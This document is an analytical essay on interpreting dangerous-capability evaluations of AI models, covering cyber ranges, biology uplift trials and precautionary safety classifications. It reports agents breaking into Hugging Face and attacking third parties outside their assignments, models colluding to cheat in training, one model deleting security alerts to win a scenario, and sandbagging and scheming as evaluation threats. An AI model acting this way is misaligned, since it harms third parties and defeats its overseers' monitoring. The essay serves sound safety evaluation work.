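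By the same formula, easy tests are better for showing that a dangerous capability is absent. In an invented example, a dangerous model passes an easy exercise in 95% of runs and a harmless one passes in 30%. A single failure then shifts the odds 14-fold towards harmless. On a hard exercise, where the pass rates are 30% and 1%, it takes about eight failures to shift the odds that far. However, one success on the hard exercise shifts them 30-fold towards dangerous, so evaluators need both kinds of exercise. The discussion of the forum post *dangerous capability tests should be harder* includes a similar proposal for several levels of test, each matching a different level of danger.

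### When failures share a cause

Independent failures each add evidence, but failures with a common cause may add almost none. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model tends to treat these alike. Kaur uses a standard correction:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of prompts per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly when it is large.

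A model might fail all 300 runs of a hacking test, with 30 runs on each of ten tasks. If it always gets the same result on the same task, the correlation between runs of a task is 1 and there are only ten independent results. The evaluators can then conclude only that the model solves fewer than about 26% of tasks of this kind. Treating all 300 runs as independent would wrongly lower that limit to 1%.

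Readers can rarely make this correction from published reports. Anthropic sampled five responses from Claude 2, an early model, to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful responses to four of the prompts. Kaur points out that readers can calculate a rate per prompt but not per response, although responses are what users receive. None of the nine developer reports that Kaur reviewed gave the correlation.

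A fault in the set-up is worse, because it can affect every run. If the scaffold cuts off long outputs or a tool returns the wrong error message, a thousand failures are no better evidence that the model lacks the capability than one. The same is true if the model deliberately underperforms. To tell inability from these other explanations, evaluators have to change something that might be causing every failure, for example by giving the task to a second team with its own scaffold.

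Attempts by skilled testers are easy to overcount. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, basing each on the reply to the last, has made only one independent attempt. For a second, Kaur would have a different expert start from the beginning, or would restart the same procedure with a new random seed and nothing carried over.

### "Cooling Tower"

In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's industrial range, "Cooling Tower", with a budget of 100 million tokens per run. AISI warned against reading this failure as inability, because the model had got stuck in the IT sections.

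These runs were failed attempts at the whole range, so they put an upper bound on the rate of completing it. But they all ended in the IT sections, so AISI never tested the model on the industrial steps that come after. The results are therefore compatible with any success rate on those steps, from 0% to 100%. Evaluators could have tested the industrial skills by starting the model from a point beyond the IT sections, as in the milestone method.

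In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had completed the range in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. AISI presents this as an example of how later versions of the same model can change its estimates. A larger token budget, which often explains late successes, is unlikely to explain this one, since AISI gives the same limit of 100 million tokens in both reports. AISI doesn't mention a change of scaffold either.

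Chance may have contributed to the difference between the checkpoints. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, a true success rate of 10% would have produced no successes 35% of the time. A real improvement is more likely, given the newer checkpoint's better results on "The Last Ones", but the improvement may not have been in industrial hacking. If the earlier checkpoint already had the industrial skills, getting better at ordinary IT attacks would have been enough for the newer one to succeed.

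The success in May doesn't show that the null result in April was wrong. It is still true that the April checkpoint didn't complete the range within 100 million tokens, and still unknown whether it could have done so with more, since its performance on AISI's ranges was rising up to the limit. But a business that read the April result as "Mythos Preview can't attack industrial networks" would have been relying on a claim that the evidence never supported and that a newer version of the same model soon undermined.

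The newer checkpoint also provides the positive control that AISI lacked in April. Until a model completed "Cooling Tower", AISI could not rule out that a flaw in the range made it impossible. Now that one has, failures by other models are more informative. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would fail all ten attempts only 3% of the time. But three successes in ten attempts are also compatible with a success rate of 7%, and a model with that rate would fail all ten about half the time.

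The first tests of Zero Energy, AISI's harder range, showed that a model could complete it, because the two Astra models did so while GPT-5.6 Sol failed. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI wants readers to treat the Astra results as "a floor, not a ceiling". According to Help Net Security, AISI expects that those results could improve with better scaffolding, larger budgets or a person steering the model. The same changes might help GPT-5.6 Sol, so its zero completions on this range may understate what it can do.

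### The assumptions behind inability arguments

A safety case based on inability must show that failed tests mean a model can't cause the harm. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identify three assumptions this requires: the evaluators have thought of every relevant threat, failure at the proxy tasks implies failure at the real ones, and elicitation was adequate. They think developers may be able to justify all three for misuse by people, but see no clear way to do so for a model that causes harm by itself.

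Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, examine that harder case. By scheming they mean that a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They break the risk into three factors:

P(unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes).

An inability argument tries to show that the first or the last factor is close to zero. Because the factors multiply, one very small factor makes the product very small. The hard part is showing that a factor is that small.

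Balesni and colleagues have evaluators draw a graph of the capabilities that could lead to harm and how they depend on each other. The evaluators then write tasks for every capability, estimate the chance that the model can do each task, and combine the estimates. Assuming that the threat list is complete now means assuming both that no capability is missing from the graph and that every capability in it has a task to test it. If a capability has no task, evaluators may rely on a similar task instead, but only if they have good reason to think that a model bad at one would be bad at the other.

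No test can confirm that a list of routes to harm is complete, but evaluators can roughly estimate how many they have missed by having two teams make lists separately. Suppose one team lists 20 routes and the other lists 15, with 12 on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's routes. If it also found 60% of all routes, there are 25 in total. The two lists together contain 23, so both teams missed two. The real number is probably higher, because teams with similar training tend to overlook the same things. A model acting by itself may also find routes that neither team would think of.

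The assumption about proxies is easier to test. Barnett and Thiergart explain that success at the proxy has to be necessary for success at the dangerous task. Whether it is necessary depends on the attacker. For example, if a model can't teach someone to use a pipette, that would not be reassuring about an attacker with a science degree, who doesn't need the lesson. It might suggest that the model can't help a beginner make a bioweapon, because beginners struggle to measure tiny volumes of liquid. But a commenter on *dangerous capability tests should be harder*, who learned the skill as a high-school intern, calls this "a very thin line of defense".

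Evaluators can check a proxy by looking for models that fail it but succeed at something harder. If a model fails the short exercises but completes a cyber range, the exercises don't test a skill that the range requires. If 15 models fail the exercises and none completes the range, the 95% upper bound on the share of such models that could complete it is still about 18%, and higher if the models are closely related. Both tests are simulations, so evaluators still have to assume that results on the range carry over to a real network.

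Evaluators can also partly test the assumption about elicitation, because any higher score from the same model shows that earlier testing did not elicit its full ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an example. In the first tests on a cyber benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory error. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several.

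For misuse, evaluators only have to be better than attackers at eliciting the model's capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can outdo amateurs, especially if they can fine-tune the model and work with a version without safety training. They doubt that evaluators can match a state, and if the weights leak, attackers can use the same methods as the evaluators. With an autonomous model there is no human attacker to outperform, so evaluators would have to get close to the model's true limit, which nobody knows how to recognise.

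Evaluators would also have to rule out sandbagging. Balesni and colleagues suggest showing that the model can't sandbag, monitoring its reasoning for signs that it intends to, or preventing sandbagging, for example by fine-tuning on good answers. The first approach is circular if sandbagging requires the capability being tested, because the model might be hiding that capability. Monitoring works only if the model can't conceal its reasoning. Fine-tuning can miss a skill if the examples use a different method from the one the model is best at.

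Developers can also compare a model with its predecessors, since a larger model that suddenly does worse on a dangerous task deserves investigation. This works only if the models are otherwise comparable and their skills grow predictably. It would also miss underperformance if every model in the series had underperformed from the start.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations based on observed behaviour can't establish upper bounds on capabilities. This is right if the bound has to hold for every future prompt, scaffold and kind of training. They propose that regulation should halt AI development when a developer can't justify the assumptions behind its evaluations. They also think many of these assumptions can't currently be justified, so the rule could stop a developer whose model had failed every test for dangerous capabilities. Whether that is reasonable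 depends on who should bear the burden of proof, which the test results can't settle.

For weak models, their conclusion is too pessimistic. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) considers GPT-2, a language model from 2019, unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but still recommends a large safety margin because later scaffolds may make a model more capable. AISI also accepts inability arguments for models with low enough capabilities, but says confidence in those arguments should fall as results approach the threshold for danger. By that standard, GPT-2's failure at a network attack would be good evidence of inability. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint's failure at "Cooling Tower" was much weaker evidence, because the same checkpoint had already taken over another simulated network.

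## From test results to claims about real-world harm

Taking over a simulated network harms nobody, and a model that can do it may still fail against a real company. AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the network, told it to attack and left nobody on guard. A real intruder has to get in first and may then have to deal with a security team. In rough terms,

P(takeover of a real network) = a × t × s,

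where a is the chance that the attacker gets into the network at all, t is the chance that the model would then take it over if nobody interfered, and s is the chance that nobody stops it in time. A range like "The Last Ones" measures only t, and only for one network. If t is 60%, the product is 27% when a is 50% and s is 90%, but only 1.2% when a is 10% and s is 20%. Even 1.2% would be a problem for companies as a group. An attacker who tried 100 of them, with independent results, would have a 70% chance of taking over at least one.

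### What the tests leave out

The most obvious omission from the tests is defenders. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55% once an automated defender began changing the network's rules during the attack. The company built the defender, so it has an interest in this result. The wide range suggests the benefit depends heavily on the network.

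Defenders also need time to react. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, AISI's harder range, took 15.4 hours. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A security team that noticed the intrusion at the start and cut it off within five hours would have stopped all 12 runs. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team, so AISI couldn't test whether one would have noticed the intrusion.

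A model has no reason to avoid setting off alarms if they have no consequences. Suppose an attack includes 30 actions that a defender might notice, each with an independent 5% chance of being noticed. The chance that all 30 go unnoticed is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If the model could succeed with only ten such actions, the chance would be about 60%. The log of a run on an unmonitored range shows how many detectable actions the model took, but we can't tell from it whether the model could have succeeded with fewer.

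Evaluators also choose tasks that software can score. On Zero Energy, the goal was to obtain one secret that proved control of the research systems. A criminal who got that far would still have to find something worth stealing or a way to extort money, and nobody scored those steps. CSIS points out that AI training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding. A test of checkable tasks therefore measures the skills developers have trained most, and it may overstate how well a model would do at the rest of an attack. Bengio and colleagues describe current systems as good at some very hard tasks but weak at some simpler ones, such as recovering from basic errors in long pieces of work.

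Some omissions make a test harder than a real attack. Zero Energy had no employees for the model to deceive and no forgotten old systems, both of which give real intruders a way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK body that advises organisations on computer security, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Haigh said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But Help Net Security quotes him as saying it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks by themselves. The two statements are consistent because many companies are neither hardened nor watched by a capable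 team.

The tested model may also differ from the one an attacker can use. AISI disabled the Astra models' cyber safeguards, so its results don't show what a customer could do with the public versions. Those safeguards may not keep similar skills from attackers for long. Haigh estimates that models with downloadable weights trail the best models by four to six months, so they would have comparable skills during 2027. Anyone who downloads such a model can try to remove its safeguards.

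### How far AISI's claim extends

AISI claims that Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it has access. This is a lower bound, and each of the claim's other qualifications corresponds to something the range left out. The table shows what evidence would justify dropping them.

| Limit in the claim | Evidence that would remove it | AISI's range results by December 2026 |
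|---|---|---|
| Small networks | Success on large networks with cloud services | None: Zero Energy is also small and has no cloud services |
| Weakly defended | Success on hardened networks, then against a security team | Two OpenAI models completed a hardened range that had no security team |
| Access already gained | Success from outside the network | None: AISI plans to test this |

In April, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, and would also follow how AI-run security tests perform on real systems. Companies already pay people to break into their networks and report what they find. If a model did this for a varied sample of companies, the results would bear on all three limits, though companies that volunteered might be better defended than average.

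Zero Energy partly removes the second limit. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that Zero Energy's security controls are stronger than those of "The Last Ones". The two Astra models also had to discover their own route instead of finding one the designers had planted, which is closer to what a real attacker has to do.

According to Engadget, AISI spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete it. However, the prediction was for the range as designed, without the misconfigured router. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the models started from "a position of assumed compromise", though without login credentials. The next version will have one starting point outside the network and another inside it. Testing both would let AISI estimate a and t separately.

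None of these results supports a broader claim about Mythos Preview, because they come from tests of other models. AISI tested only OpenAI models on Zero Energy and expects to test other developers' models later. The Astra models may be far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, but showing this would require testing Mythos Preview on the same range. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the existing results already show it.

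Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown weaknesses in widely used programs and mobile devices. Developers had introduced these weaknesses by accident, so the test did not rely on flaws planted by an evaluator. But attacking a company involves more than breaking one program, so this result is evidence that the model can find and exploit weaknesses, not that it can take over networks.

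### Whether Mythos Preview's abilities were overstated

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but considered it too dangerous for general release, so it gave access to selected organisations. It also started Project Glasswing, a programme with up to $100 million in credits for finding weaknesses in important software. Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating. In June, the research organisation Epoch AI collected the public evidence. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes vulnerability discovery, which means finding a weakness in software, from exploit development, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack. Much of the argument had treated the two as one skill.

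The evidence for a large advance is strongest for exploit development. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model that sceptics most often compared with it, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview could often write exploits that let an attacker run any code they like, which earlier models could rarely do.

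Sceptics had replied that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many benchmarks. Epoch AI gives two explanations. Some of the tests used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and on others both models scored near the maximum, which hides any difference between them. Newer and harder benchmarks showed a clear gap.

The index still has weaknesses as evidence of danger. Much of the jump comes from four sources, including a benchmark that Anthropic made. Another, ExploitGym, uses 898 real vulnerabilities but switches off standard security protections. ExploitBench, which also contributed to the jump, leaves them on, so the advance doesn't depend entirely on easy conditions. But most of the benchmarks give the model a target already known to be vulnerable.

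The most striking evidence on vulnerability discovery is a count of serious weaknesses recorded at 21 organisations, which was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos Preview also found subtle faults that had survived for years in heavily tested software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of weakness.

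The sceptics' best reply is that Project Glasswing also paid for much more searching. The count was 142% above average, or about 2.4 times the average. If the organisations had spent five times as much on the search, they would have found fewer weaknesses per dollar than before, and an older model might have done as well with the same money. Epoch AI considers this a serious possibility.

Two other pieces of evidence suggest that older models were already good at discovery. AISLE, a start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the weaknesses that Anthropic showcased, though recognising a weakness may be much easier than finding it in a large program. The other evidence comes from curl, a widely used and heavily audited program whose maintainers had reportedly already run several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor weakness in curl and raised four false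 alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was better than the earlier tools.

Epoch AI infers that the earlier tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. But even a far better model would have found little if the audits had left very few weaknesses in the program. The result suggests that curl doesn't have many weaknesses that only Mythos Preview can find. It provides little evidence about less carefully maintained software, where an attacker would probably look first.

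Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large improvement in exploit development, but that its advantage in finding weaknesses on a fixed budget is uncertain. That advantage may lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which weaknesses are serious. This could still matter in practice, because people have to check each report.

Sceptics also pointed to the lack of a disaster after GPT-5.5's release, but this argument is weak. Developers monitor their models and build in safeguards, and attackers need time to put a new tool to use, so a few months might pass without a disaster even if the model had the skill.

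It is no longer safe to assume that AI models don't find new kinds of attack. Clarke's *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers* quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying in April that the new models were "not finding new attacks" but only exposing more vulnerabilities, though he also called models like Mythos "warning shots". By December, AISI had seen the Astra models devise new techniques and find routes that nobody had planted, although this was in a simulation and with different models from those Horne was discussing.

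It is still unknown whether Mythos Preview finds more weaknesses per dollar than its predecessors. To find out, the models would have to search the same programs with the same budget. Irregular's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol comes closer to such a test. Astra found weaknesses that Sol had missed, and its successful runs cost much less, assuming the same price per token for both models. This shows that a newer model can be better at finding weaknesses without spending more, but it doesn't show that Mythos Preview was.

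### Biology: from a written plan to the laboratory

In cyber security, a model can carry out much of an attack itself, so a good test can come close to a real one. In biology, a person also has to obtain materials and do the experiments, so a test of written advice leaves out most of the points where an attempt could fail.

AISI reported in 2025 that non-experts who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. This is an odds ratio, so it doesn't mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. Suppose that 20% of the internet group had succeeded, which is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives about 1.2 to 1, or a probability of 54%. The success rate would have risen 2.7-fold, which is still a large effect, but only on writing a protocol.

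A randomised trial then tested 153 novices in a laboratory, some with access to models from mid-2025. Of those with access, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. CSIS notes that the difference was not significant.

The trial was too small to rule out that the models helped. The percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so the main comparison depends on the nine people who finished. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.8, so the models could have cut the chance of finishing to a fifth or nearly tripled it. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, around four times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

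A second analysis used the results for individual tasks, which more people completed. It estimated that access to the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with anything from a 26% reduction in success to an increase of 162%. Three claims that people might base on this interval fare differently:

| Claim about a typical task | Does the interval support it? |
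|---|---|
| The models don't help novices | No, because it includes large improvements |
| The models help novices | Not firmly, because it includes 1 and values below it |
| The models don't make novices five times as successful | Yes, for these models and conditions |

The values inside the interval aren't all equally plausible. If we treat it as a range of probable values and assume the logarithm of the ratio has a bell-shaped distribution, there is about an 85% chance that the models helped at all and a 13% chance that they at least doubled success. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a doubling. Whether a 13% chance is acceptable depends on what a doubling would lead to, so an evaluator should decide before the trial how large an effect would be worrying.

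The estimate of 1.4 calls for some caution because it comes from a post hoc analysis, which the researchers hadn't planned before the trial. Data can usually be analysed in several ways, and an analysis chosen after seeing the results is more likely to show a pattern that arose by chance.

The two results are compatible, even though the models appear to help with single tasks but not with the whole sequence. If a project needed three tasks in a row and each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance of finishing would be about 2.7 times as high (1.4³). That increase is just inside the interval for the whole sequence. The interval also includes no benefit, which could happen if the models help with the easier tasks but one hard step still stops nearly everyone.

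Models helped non-experts write plans, but nobody has shown that this help carried over to the laboratory. The protocol study and the trial therefore don't settle whether AI helps novices make viruses. The trial also can't set an upper bound on how much later models could help, or on how much models could help people who already have laboratory skills.

The gap between results on a computer and results in a laboratory may be smaller for experts. CSIS describes work from August 2026 in which researchers used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked, a success rate of a little over 5%. This low rate was good enough because the researchers were able to test hundreds of candidates. A novice without their equipment could do little with the same designs.

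### Incidents as evidence

Models sometimes act on the real world without anyone having planned it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in showed that models can get into a real company's systems when no evaluator has prepared them as a target, which no simulated range could have shown. Several of the objections to tests also do not apply to it, because the systems were in use and nobody had built a route into them.

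One incident shows that something can happen as firmly as one verified success shows that a model can do a task. Any claim based on the incident should state the conditions. Hundreds of agents took part, so the incident doesn't show what a single agent could do. It also counts as one success rather than hundreds, because the agents were all part of one attack on one company. Hugging Face's defences may have been stronger or weaker than those of other firms, so the incident doesn't show how the agents would do elsewhere.

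A single event doesn't show how often such events happen unless we also know how many times one could have happened. One break-in in 100 similar tests would suggest a rate of about 1%, while one in 10,000 would suggest 0.01%. The count of incidents is also uncertain, because some may go unnoticed. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that the unwanted behaviour in each case known by early August took at least several days to detect, and in some cases weeks or months.

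Later disclosures showed that the July event was not isolated. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. "Unauthorised activity" can cover much less than a break-in, and one agent may have affected several organisations in the same run, so this doesn't mean there were 100 break-ins. The figure also isn't enough to work out how often such activity occurs.

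AISI had its own incident that month, for which the number of runs is known. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one security challenge. That is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. But the runs involved several models, so the average may not match any single model's rate. They also all used the same challenge, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, so the interval doesn't apply to other challenges or ordinary use.

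It is harder to establish how much of an incident is due to the set-up. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* describes two opposing interpretations of the Hugging Face attack. Many AI safety researchers see a failure of alignment, meaning the models didn't act as their developers intended. Many security practitioners blame a company for neglecting basic precautions, and don't think the incident marks a new level of hacking skill. According to the essay, known methods of control would have prevented the attack, but controlling more capable agents is not a solved problem.

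The missing precautions explain how the agents got the opportunity to attack, but not how they were able to use it. Still, the practitioners have a point about how far the event generalises, because the easier the set-up made the attack, the less it shows about what the same agents could do from a properly isolated environment. The set-up may also have affected the agents' behaviour. CSIS cites a timeline in which models in training had worked together to cheat some weeks earlier, after OpenAI accidentally gave them impossible tasks.

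Of the incidents that Transformer describes, only the Hugging Face attack involved models breaking out of a test environment. In two others, Irregular had given models internet access by mistake, and in AISI's case the access was deliberate. Every incident known at that point arose during tests of cyber skills. A model told to hack something, with no safeguards against hacking, is more likely to attack a third party than one helping with a spreadsheet. The incidents are therefore poor evidence about everyday use, but better evidence about what could happen if a criminal gave a model similar instructions.

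To find out what the set-up contributed, evaluators can recreate the situation in a safe simulation and change one thing at a time. Besides working to secure its test environment, AISI (2026) investigated how alignment failures had contributed to its own incident, and it has run such simulations with a newer model. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't address internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they expressly prohibited it.

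One sentence in the instructions reduced the rate from 12% to 0.4%, about thirtyfold. Both sets of runs used the same model, so the instructions changed its propensity to attack, not its skill. A rate measured in one set-up can therefore be badly wrong for another. Even the lower rate isn't negligible for a developer that tests on a large scale, because 10,000 such runs would produce about 40 attacks.

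## Classifying a model and wording the claim while the evidence is unsettled

A developer has to choose safeguards for a new model before anyone can run a laboratory trial with it or see how real attackers use it. Tests at that stage often show considerable skill but don't establish that the model has reached a capability threshold. In such cases, OpenAI and Anthropic have both applied the stronger safeguards without claiming that the model has the capability.

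### Precautionary classifications

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs programs for its user, as High. OpenAI said in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition, but that earlier models had already been "on the cusp" and several small improvements could add up to crossing the threshold. This is a good reason to compare each model with more than its immediate predecessor. If every release were 5% better than the last, skill would double after 15 releases without any single step looking alarming.

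The test results were mixed. On questions about practical laboratory know-how, the model beat the 80th-percentile expert but not the experts' consensus answers. It did worse than the median expert at correcting faulty laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. However, SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which biased the comparison against o3, and four out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

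Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that didn't refuse. They thought it would mainly help people who already had laboratory experience, and that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced user back by months. OpenAI had no trial of novices, although its threshold is about them. OpenAI used almost the same wording for GPT-5 the following month.

Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that the model had reached the threshold, but the model's relevant knowledge had improved so much that the company could no longer clearly rule it out. Anthropic has concluded that later models did not cross CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. That conclusion is much harder to support than "cannot rule out", because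 it depends on all the assumptions behind an inability argument.

OpenAI classes a model as High in cyber security if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. The model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. In November 2025 OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below this level but expected models to reach it soon. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High.

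OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) bases this decision on three "canary thresholds", each using one benchmark to test a different skill. OpenAI had found that past cyber attacks with severe consequences all required these three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds, which OpenAI considers necessary but not sufficient for a High classification.

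The clearest improvement was on OpenAI's cyber ranges, where the model passed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. A pass required only one success in 16 attempts, so a model with a true success rate of 5% would pass a scenario 56% of the time. Failing all 16 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 17%. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can complete a scenario at all, but it is weak evidence of how consistently the model can do so.

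To measure consistency, OpenAI used CVE-Bench, a set of real vulnerabilities in web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it lacked consistency. Each model had three attempts at each of 34 challenges, so the scores differ by about three successes out of 102. If the pass mark lay between the two scores, the difference in result could easily have been due to chance.

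OpenAI acknowledges that its ranges don't yet represent a hardened target whose defences and monitoring could disrupt an attack. In one scenario, the model had to avoid detection. It set off too many alerts, then found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts and took the flag. After OpenAI closed this loophole, the model never succeeded. Its earlier success is still evidence of danger, because real networks contain careless mistakes too. Irregular also tested the model on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, and the model solved none of them.

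### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

A model reaches the Critical threshold in cyber security if it has either of two abilities. The first is developing, without human intervention, working zero-day exploits (attacks on previously unknown weaknesses) of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems. The second is devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

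On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level. It cited preliminary evaluations and expert assessments but published no scores. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring for risky actions wherever the model could use tools, including during training. By 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met it.

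By then OpenAI had stronger evidence. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known weaknesses into attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recent weaknesses in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown weaknesses. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also combined several weaknesses in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

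These impressive results show that the model can succeed at least once, but they don't match every point of the definition. The definition requires "many" systems, while the announcement describes one browser and one operating system. It leaves out how many attempts failed and how much the experts contributed. It also describes the threshold as working "without a person guiding each step", a lower standard than working without human intervention. OpenAI left further details to the model's system card. AISI's results on Zero Energy, which are closer to the threshold's second ability, came later.

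Even so, OpenAI changed its wording from "cannot rule out" to "meets" after new tests. The precautions gave it time to learn more in the 25 days between the two announcements.

### How likely is likely enough

A developer doesn't need to think that a model probably has a capability before acting on the possibility. Let p be the probability that it does. If the developer adds safeguards and the model turns out to lack the capability, it has paid a needless cost F. If it leaves them out and the model has the capability, the cost is M. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)F and that of not acting is pM, so acting is better when

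p > F / (F + M).

If a missed capability would cost 20 times as much as needless safeguards, the bar is 1/21, or about 5%.

Test results can move p across this bar. Suppose that an evaluator starts with p at 10% and that a model without the capability always fails. If a capable model would succeed in 30% of runs, three failures in a row bring p below the bar. If it would succeed in only 5%, 16 failures in a row are needed. In either case, one verified success puts p far above the bar.

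The rule also defines "cannot rule out" to mean that p is still above the bar. Without a stated bar, the phrase is true of nearly every model, since no number of failures can bring p to exactly zero.

Nobody can measure F and M precisely, particularly when M includes deaths. The rule is still useful for checking whether a decision makes sense. A developer who puts p at 5% and does nothing must believe that a miss would be less than 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

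Different safeguards should also have different probability thresholds. Suppose missing a dangerous capability causes a loss of 100 units, unnecessary monitoring a loss of 1, and an unnecessary delay a loss of 20. Monitoring is then worthwhile if the probability that the model has the capability is above 1%, but delay is worthwhile only if it is above 17%. At 10%, the developer should monitor the model and release it on time. A single label such as High obscures these differences because it triggers a package of safeguards at once.

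The bar also depends on how well the safeguards work, because M should include only the harm they would prevent. With costs of 1 and 20, safeguards that prevented only half the harm would raise the bar from 5% to 9%. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% it did not refuse would still have to get past OpenAI's other safeguards.

### Arguments for and against precaution

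The main argument for precaution is that evidence arrives late and some harms are irreversible. A developer can remove needless safeguards after a month, but it can't undo an epidemic. Test scores also usually understate what a model can do, so a model that tests close to the threshold may already be over it. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI in *Risky Business* for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. It calls this kind of precaution essential for reducing the risks of new technologies.

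Early safeguards can also cause little disruption. After releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI sent suspicious requests to an older model with weaker cyber skills. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company expected this to affect only a very small share of traffic.

Astra's safeguards are more burdensome. OpenAI warned that they could slow or stop legitimate work, including network defense and some tasks with no obvious connection to security. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. If attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, every week of restricted access hinders defenders and prevents little harm. In the decision rule, this raises F and lowers M.

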